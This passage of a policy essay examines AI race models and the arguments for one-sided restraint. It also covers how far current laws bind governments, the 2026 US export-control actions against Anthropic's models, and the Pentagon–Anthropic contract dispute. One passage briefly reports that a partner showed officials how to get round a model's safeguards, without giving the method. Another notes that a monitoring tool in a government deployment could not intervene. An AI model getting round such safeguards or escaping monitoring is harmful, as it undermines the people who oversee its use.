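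*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how strongly the incentive to be careful depends on how much a player loses in a disaster. Two players who are always careful earn 59 each. A careless player facing a careful one expects to earn 121.6 if no disaster happens and nothing if one does. Mutual care is stable only when the risk from carelessness is above about 51.5 per cent, and carelessness stops being stable only above about 92 per cent. These thresholds are high because a disaster only wipes out the player's winnings. If it also killed the player's family, a much smaller risk would be enough to deter carelessness.

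### The arithmetic of fewer racers

Defenders of one-sided restraint can argue that it reduces the risk of accidents. Suppose two developers are racing, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that both avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the total risk is 19 per cent. If one developer stops, the risk falls by nearly half, to 10 per cent, without any agreement from the other.

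This calculation holds only if the accidents are independent and the remaining developer stays as careful as before. If both developers use the same methods, one flaw could cause accidents at both, and the total risk might be close to 10 per cent whether one or both race. If the remaining developer hired the other's staff and hurried, raising its own risk to 19 per cent, the other's decision to stop would not have reduced the total risk. The remaining developer might equally slow down once it had no close competitor.

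The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* excludes this benefit because only the winner's AI can cause doom, so pausing alone does not reduce the risk. In the comments, its author accepts that if a loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing could be the better choice whatever the rival did. With the 10 per cent figures, joining the race adds nine points of disaster risk, while staying out means losing in the 90 per cent of cases where the rival avoids disaster. Pausing alone is then the better choice if disaster is more than ten times as bad as losing.

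### Racing to the Precipice

Most formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). *Racing to the Precipice* models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster that ruins everyone is 1 minus the winner's safety, so a winner with safety of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

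A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its enmity, e. If its enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, where s is its safety level and e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk. The expected gain and the expected added risk balance when s = μ/(en). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity,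 and rises with μ.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer safety precautions. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a comfortable margin can therefore be careful, which is close to Amodei's reason for wanting to protect the American lead before slowing down.

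The formulas give these chances of disaster for some sample values:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk in this model is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. With enmity of 0.5 and μ (the importance of skill) of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

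Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. A merger would worry anyone who fears concentrated power, and the model can't properly account for that concern. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that it assumes a disaster hits all competitors equally, but abuse doesn't, because the abuser gains from it. Armstrong and colleagues also set aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival winning. In the first example of the backfire condition, restraint does harm only if abuse is at least 4/3 times as bad as the alternative, which corresponds to enmity of 4/3, so the model excludes the case that critics of restraint care about most.

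### What later models changed

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. When a small advantage nearly guarantees victory, knowing a rival's capability can make both sides reckless, as Armstrong and colleagues found. When luck matters more, open information is safer than secrecy, because countries that discover they are far apart compete less. The paper also assumes that the loser's mistakes can cause disasters. Both sides then take fewer precautions, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

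*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they move faster and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Consolidation can help in some environments, but it again trades one danger in the backfire condition, accidents, for the other, abuse. A merger that lowered the risk of accidents by two percentage points and raised the risk of abuse by two would be worthwhile only if accidents were worse than abuse.

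*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two rival states and allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Each state can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make the technology safe before building it. The better choice depends on C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that pausing is better when C is above about 1.6 if the rival also pauses, or above about 8.9 if the rival races.

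Both states race below the threshold of 1.6, and both pause above 8.9 even without a promise. In between they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a head start counts for less. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion, and it is the scenario that people who warn about China have in mind.

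Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the assumptions deserve a close look. The 15 per cent figure is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. The states also choose only once, whereas real governments could watch each other and change course.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes that last limitation. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and the danger grows as the gap widens. At low risk, firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and at high risk racing is no longer stable.

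In one of their middle-range examples, two firms that are level would each earn about 16 per cent more by pacing together than by racing together. A firm with a small lead that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced, a small loss but enough to make it prefer racing. At higher risk, the leader gains by slowing briefly even against a rival that always races, because the time it spends out of danger is worth more than the lead it gives up. An exemption makes restraint unprofitable in the two simple games above, but not always when firms can adjust their speed during the race.

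Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of disaster. If the firms cared about harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, indifference to others' harm, and the contest itself, and a rival's promise addresses only the contest.

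Penalties can also change which strategy is best. *To regulate or not* (2019) models teams that share a market in proportion to their speed, but the public may discover that a team is unsafe and stop using its products. Suppose cutting corners doubles a team's speed and precautions cost nothing. In a single round between two teams, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, provided the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent. An exempt actor, or one whose work is secret, faces almost no chance of discovery.

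Most of these models have two players, though *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. They also treat a government as a competitor rather than as the body that writes the rules, so they are more useful for assessing the version of the critics' argument about rivals than the version about one's own government.

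### Errors on both sides

Comparing restraint with an ideal when the likely alternative is worse is a mistake that economists call the nirvana fallacy. Some critics compare restricted access with a world where citizens use powerful AI to keep the state in check. Without the restriction, the more likely outcome may be that a few companies sell their best models to spy agencies anyway. If the chance of abuse would have risen to 7 per cent without restraint, restraint that brings it to 8 per cent adds one percentage point instead of three, and the break-even ratio in the first example rises from 4/3 to 4.

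Advocates make the same mistake when they defend a universal rule and then support a bill that exempts the armed forces. They should also allow for their campaign producing the weaker law. If it were equally likely to produce either rule from the earlier examples, other disasters would fall by an average of five points and abuse would rise by an average of 1.75 points. The break-even ratio would be just under 3, far below the 12 for the universal rule.

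Another error is to treat a rival's conduct as fixed. The claim that China will race whatever America does may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and people often treat it as needing no evidence. The Precipice model shows how much can depend on the rival's response. If two teams have maximum enmity, a μ of 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, each chooses safety of 0.5 and the risk of an accident is 50 per cent. If one team then publicly commits to full safety and its rival doesn't react, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and the risk falls slightly, to about 44 per cent. But the rival's best reply is to raise its own safety to about 0.82, because it is now likely to win and has more to lose from an accident. The risk then falls to about 12 per cent, and the careful team wins a third of the time, which leaves it better off than it was in the race.

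The rival must see the commitment and believe it, which is hard to ensure. The commitment also raises the rival's chance of a safe victory from 25 to 54 per cent, a bad trade for anyone who fears that rival more than an accident. Real rivals may not respond so sensibly either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a country that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if the lagging country isn't very capable. It isn't obvious that China meets either condition.

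Defenders of one-sided restraint make the opposite mistake when they count the fall from 19 to 10 per cent and assume the remaining developer will carry on as before. Developers who race can make yet another mistake. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a firm that keeps believing its rival is about to stop, and so overestimates what it will gain by going a little further. If firms can immediately see when a rival stops, and each knows the other is rational, they never go beyond the point where even this firm would quit. They can race until disaster is certain if detection is slow or trust is low.

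Misjudging a rival has done harm before. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. They also quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

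People also accept arguments that suit them, though this doesn't show which arguments are true. A developer that already wants to build the technology can justify it by claiming that a rival will build it anyway. Companies that expect to be among the survivors like the claim that concentrated AI is safer, and those who would have to obey a rule like the claim that any rule leads to tyranny.

One way to test an argument about restraint is to reverse the parties. An American official who wants China to accept limits while the Pentagon stays exempt could ask whether he would advise Beijing to sign the same text. A developer who says that stopping is pointless because a competitor would take its place should ask whether that competitor would soon supply the promised benefits too. If so, the public would lose little by the developer's absence. If not, stopping would delay more than the developer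 admits.

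## Whether the rules now in force bind governments

Restraint is much more likely to backfire if it exempts the government, so the critics' case depends partly on whether the law covers the government.

A law can favour a government in two ways that people often confuse. It can exempt the government from a duty that companies have, as when a safety law doesn't apply to an army's own models. This matters most when the government has strong models of its own, and lawmakers can remove the exemption by extending the duty to the government. A law can also give officials a new power over other people's models, such as the power to order one off the market. Officials can use that power to punish a company they dislike, so the law needs to limit when and why they may use it.

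### What the AI laws exempt

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known exemption. Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whoever does the work, so a contractor that builds a targeting system for a defence ministry is as exempt as the ministry. But it covers only exclusive use for those purposes, so if the police borrow a system that the army developed, their use of it falls under the Act.

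Outside that exclusion, the Act binds public authorities. Article 5 forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, they generally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act therefore gives Europeans some protection from the police but almost none from the intelligence services.

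The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention is aimed first at public authorities and companies acting for them, and it lets each state decide how to deal with other private companies. Critics of restraint would expect the reverse. But Article 3 excludes national defence, and states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though they are still supposed to respect international human rights law in those activities.

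The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* finds that the broadest and strongest AI frameworks all specifically exclude military and related uses. It also warns defence officials that these exclusions don't fully shield them from civil rules, because the same technology serves civil and military purposes. Civil rules affect which products an army can buy and what they cost. The exemption also helps an agency that rents a commercial model less than one that builds its own, because the commercial model's developer had to follow civil law.

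In the United States, the laws that impose duties on frontier developers are state laws. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California's law has been in force since January 2026, and under it large developers must make their safety frameworks public and report any critical incidents. New York will follow in January 2027 with its RAISE Act, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The main duties in California's law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test written for companies. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so a company that supplies a hacking model to the NSA does not have to count the agency's lawful use of it as such a risk.

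Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819, the Supreme Court has barred states from controlling federal operations without the consent of Congress, so only Congress can put the Pentagon under a safety law. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, tests before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam notes that none has become law.

The critics' second premise, that the restriction exempts a powerful actor, is therefore largely true of AI-specific law when the actor is an army or an intelligence agency. But the duties they are exempt from are light. The state laws make companies publish, report and submit to audits, but don't stop anyone from training a model. The NSA gains very little advantage over the public when Anthropic has to write a safety framework. The restrictions that kept AI capabilities from the public in 2026 were Anthropic's own access list for Mythos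 and a series of federal actions that began in June.

### Older law that binds the state

Much American law that limits government is older than modern AI and restricts companies less than the state. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrain a company acting on its own. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records, even though the phone company already has them.

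*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) traces how privacy law took this shape. In 1965, the Johnson administration proposed a single database of federal records, but the proposal failed after witnesses warned Congress that a computer "neither forgives nor forgets". In 1973, an advisory committee recommended that there be no secret databases and that officials use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Congress put these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. A 1978 law on bank records likewise limited what federal agencies could obtain but left banks free to use their customers' data.

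Ramzanali and Lenhart regard this as a failure to regulate industry. Someone who fears the state may see it as a success, since Congress restrained the government first. But agencies can get around that restraint by buying from a data broker what they would need a warrant to demand, and a US intelligence report declassified in 2023 acknowledged that they buy such data. Privacy law shows that limits on the government can fail when companies are exempt and willing to sell, much as critics of AI restraint say that limits on citizens fail when the government is exempt.

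Surveillance law has another weakness. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires an agency to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. When the Act was written, reading intercepted messages took a lot of staff time, which limited how much an agency could do with messages it had lawfully collected. A model that can read everything removes that limit, and no warrant rule replaces it. People also struggle to enforce these laws because they rarely learn that an agency has watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that it was certain to affect them.

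The rules on what agencies may buy and use are more specific to AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The instructions do not cover national security systems, and agencies can waive some of the requirements.

The law of armed conflict does apply to armies. Whatever weapon they use, they must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not launch attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. This limits how an army may use an AI model in war, but not whether it may have one, and it doesn't apply to surveillance of the population in peacetime.

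The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to an agency hacking with Mythos. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, so internal rules of this kind constrain a colonel much more than they constrain a defence secretary.

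### The American orders of June 2026

The federal government's control over other people's models grew quickly in 2026, although the first step disclaimed any new power. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that Politico had published a nearly identical draft in May. The order let developers voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The government would then help choose those partners. Section 3(c) stated that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

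Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, after consulting other officials and using classified tests of the models' hacking ability. The NSA also had its own use for such models. The order calls for confidentiality and limits on use, but early access still helps an agency that looks for flaws in other people's software. However, the order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools to defend themselves, including the covered models.

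Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power. It ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

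The two steps did not legally contradict each other. Section 3(c) limited only what that section authorised, and another clause preserved every power that agencies already had. The Commerce Department already had the power to license exports, and the order's commitment not to create a licensing scheme did not prevent the department from using an existing one. The order also gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

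*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. At first the government published neither the order nor its legal basis, and the public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it.

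Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not explain which military use the models made possible, and it treated access to a model as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model's parameters or code. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

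The government's best answer relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay replies that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from its runnable version, yet the regulations don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner as an export. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, but thought a ban on all foreign access required proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the company disputed that they were.

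Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, limited its release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026), the government approved customers one by one during the preview, which went beyond the scheme in the June order. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

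Both sets of limits ended within weeks. Anthropic learned in a letter of 30 June that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that the company had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them before they caused harm, and cooperate with the government. Fable 5 became available to the public again the day after the letter. Business Standard noted that Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected partners, even without the licence requirement.

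In early July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would become generally available. A White House official denied that the government had cleared it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That may be legally correct. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products in an evening, so it had good reason to agree to anything officials requested.

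### The accord and the task force

The government's next steps relied more on agreement. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. The accord gives the government no legal power, and it doesn't ask any agency to audit its own use of AI.

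On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI and report on its risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said it would work with the Justice Department and other enforcement agencies to draw standards for developers from existing criminal and civil law. Lawyers quoted in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* doubted that this would be easy, because the laws on product liability and hacking were not written with AI models in mind.

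The other vice chair, Emil Michael, is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports an interview in which he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. Export law exists to keep sensitive technology from foreigners who might misuse it. Michael would use it to discipline American companies that don't "cooperate", a term that could mean almost anything.

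Michael also said on 4 November that the task force would publish the laws and regulations that apply to American AI laboratories "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He wanted to give the public confidence in the companies and to discourage Congress from writing a law that might "kill the industry". A month later there was no public sign of the list, although the task force may have released it without attracting attention. Even a complete list would set out what the government can require of companies, not the limits on what officials may do.

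The day after Michael spoke, the Justice Department announced a task force of its own. It will set enforcement priorities and develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That guidance could narrow prosecutors' discretion if the department publishes and follows it.

Officials then met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the year, and will have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. The White House announced no matching deadlines for itself.

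### Power without stated limits

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this imbalance its main complaint. It argues that companies face a growing number of duties, but nobody knows which agency judges compliance or what counts as failure. The government can keep a model off the market without publishing criteria or reasons, and the company cannot appeal. Cato says the likely result is jawboning, in which officials use threats to get what they could not openly order. It fears that a president could use the same powers against a company whose model he considers "too woke". It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, claims authority to act against ideological bias in AI.

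Cato slightly overstates the legal position. The June letter did cite a statute, and at least one company, Legion Legaltech, sued over it on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable's output is information the government may not control. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual process for American courts to review agencies. Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials went beyond the statute, but these cases are slower and harder to win. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating, which is faster than most lawsuits but leaves no ruling for the next company to rely on.

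Several people who had supported Trump's earlier approach to AI were also alarmed. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that the action against Anthropic "significantly escalates the centralisation of control over advanced computation", as quoted by The National. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, complained that federal policy had gone within weeks "from implausibly libertarian to increasingly draconian and opaque".

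Ball had proposed a different arrangement in 2025, in which private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify frontier developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Officials would supervise the certifiers instead of ruling on each model, which would make it harder for officials to punish one company. But certifiers would compete for the developers they judge, and might lower their standards to attract them. Someone harmed by a certified model could also lose the chance to sue.

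### Security reasons and the case for a statute

The government had reasons for acting fast and saying little. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, whose account Rozenshtein summarises, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed officials how to get round Fable's safeguards. The officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks claimed that the method made a cyberweapon operable. If he was right, a public explanation would have taught attackers the method, and months of consultation would have left them free to use it.

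Anthropic replied that the method had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that rival models could find them too. Outsiders can't tell who was right, since they have not seen all the evidence. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Both facts suggest that more than security was involved. But officials pressured OpenAI two weeks later, so Anthropic wasn't the only target. Sacks himself soon warned that it would be dangerous for America to depart from its pro-innovation strategy.

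Business Standard adds that Chinese officials were considering export restrictions on their own best models, even though cheap models had helped China extend its influence. It takes this as a hint that both governments may have real security concerns. The restrictions could also be retaliation or ordinary protectionism.

Even if the emergency was real, it justified only a temporary order. Rozenshtein wants Congress to provide clear standards and a defined process if Washington is going to treat models as security assets that it can switch on and off. Anthropic also asks for a statutory process. A statute could let officials suspend a model for a few weeks, on published grounds, and then require them to prove their case to a judge. They could show the judge secret evidence in private and publish a summary of the reasons. Such a law would have given the government most of what it needed in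 June, because the episode lasted less than three weeks.

Ramzanali and Lenhart go further, calling for a new expert agency with rules on testing, competition and privacy. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find that regulation by presidential action is less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart also doubt that industry bodies can regulate AI alone. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had suggested one modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, but Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities law and answers to a government agency. The same objection applies to Ball's certifiers if the government oversees them weakly.

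A statute won't settle the dispute over how dangerous a model must be before officials may block it. A draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers set the bar so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. People will disagree about whether that is a loophole or a safeguard, depending on whether they mainly fear the model or the official. Congress would at least have to choose a threshold in public, whereas in June a department chose one in a letter meant only for its recipient.

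A statute about blocking companies' models would leave the government's own models exempt. Congress would have to state explicitly that the duties to test models and report incidents also apply to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it looks, because agencies could report dangerous models to the congressional intelligence committees, to which presidents must already report covert operations.

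## Whether capability in private hands limits a government

A company that owns a powerful AI model can also sell it to the government, which then makes the state stronger. This is a problem for the assumption, made by critics of restraint, that a powerful model in private hands makes a government weaker.

People outside government could use AI to limit a government by trying to match its force, or by protecting their own computers and exposing what officials do. A company could also refuse to supply the tools officials want, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it denied the Pentagon two uses of Claude.

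### What the government rents

The Pentagon gets its most capable AI from private companies. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Together the four contracts are worth at most $800 million, a small sum for companies of this size. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. That is about 400 times the most it could have earned from its contract.

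Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that about 1.7 million of its 3.5 million staff used AI, up from 80,000 a year earlier, according to Infobae. His figure doesn't show how much the Pentagon's work depends on AI, since a clerk drafting emails presumably counts the same as an analyst studying targets.

Anthropic said in early 2026 that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, the Congressional Research Service noted in March. The military used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to court filings cited in NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban*.

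If the companies stopped making new models, the government would still have the old ones. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a copy of Claude running on a classified system, and the copy does not get worse with time.

The government could also try to build its own model. El Capitan, the supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, has about 44,000 processors suitable for AI, which is within the range Peter Barnett gives for training a frontier model. But El Capitan is also used for other work, and skilled people are harder to find than chips. If only a few hundred researchers are critical to frontier development, as the MIRI team believes, a government project would have to recruit many of them, perhaps from companies that had stopped because they thought the work was too dangerous. The government could probably build a capable model, but it would start well behind.

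Officials have the quicker option of compelling a company to help. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. He didn't carry out the threat, so nobody knows whether the courts would have allowed it. The government still depends on private suppliers, which is why a halt by those suppliers can reduce the chance of abuse in the backfire condition. But the government would have the means and the motive to end that dependence.

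### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon since March 2025 with Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

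In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic objected partly because the law had fallen behind, since AI makes possible what older statutes "were not written to address". Limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses would give little protection against surveillance that those statutes don't cover.

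These limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores recorded by a monitoring tool in Claude Gov, and the tool could not intervene. If officials had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it only through a leak, if at all.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out.

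Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems. He also announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

This was far more dangerous to Anthropic than losing a $200 million contract. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. It feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars of its total revenue for 2026. A government can thus put much more pressure on a supplier through the supplier's other customers than by cancelling its own order.

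OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the same day. By its own account, it accepted use for all lawful purposes but kept control of its safety systems, provided its models only through the cloud and kept security-cleared staff involved. It also said it ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. But the published weapons restriction applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

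After criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI said the NSA would need a separate agreement. Amodei dismissed the original safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. His company had just lost the business, but his complaint about the weapons clause seems fair. The surveillance clause is stronger, and Anthropic's public refusal may have helped OpenAI obtain it.

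### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two procurement laws. On 26 March, Judge Lin in California suspended the federal ban, the order to contractors and the designation under one of the laws. She ruled against the government on 27 August, finding that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

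The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, though he never withdrew it. They also dropped the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Lin thought the government was not acting as if it really feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

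The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was considering the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the other law but held that this one required no bad motive. It wrote that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

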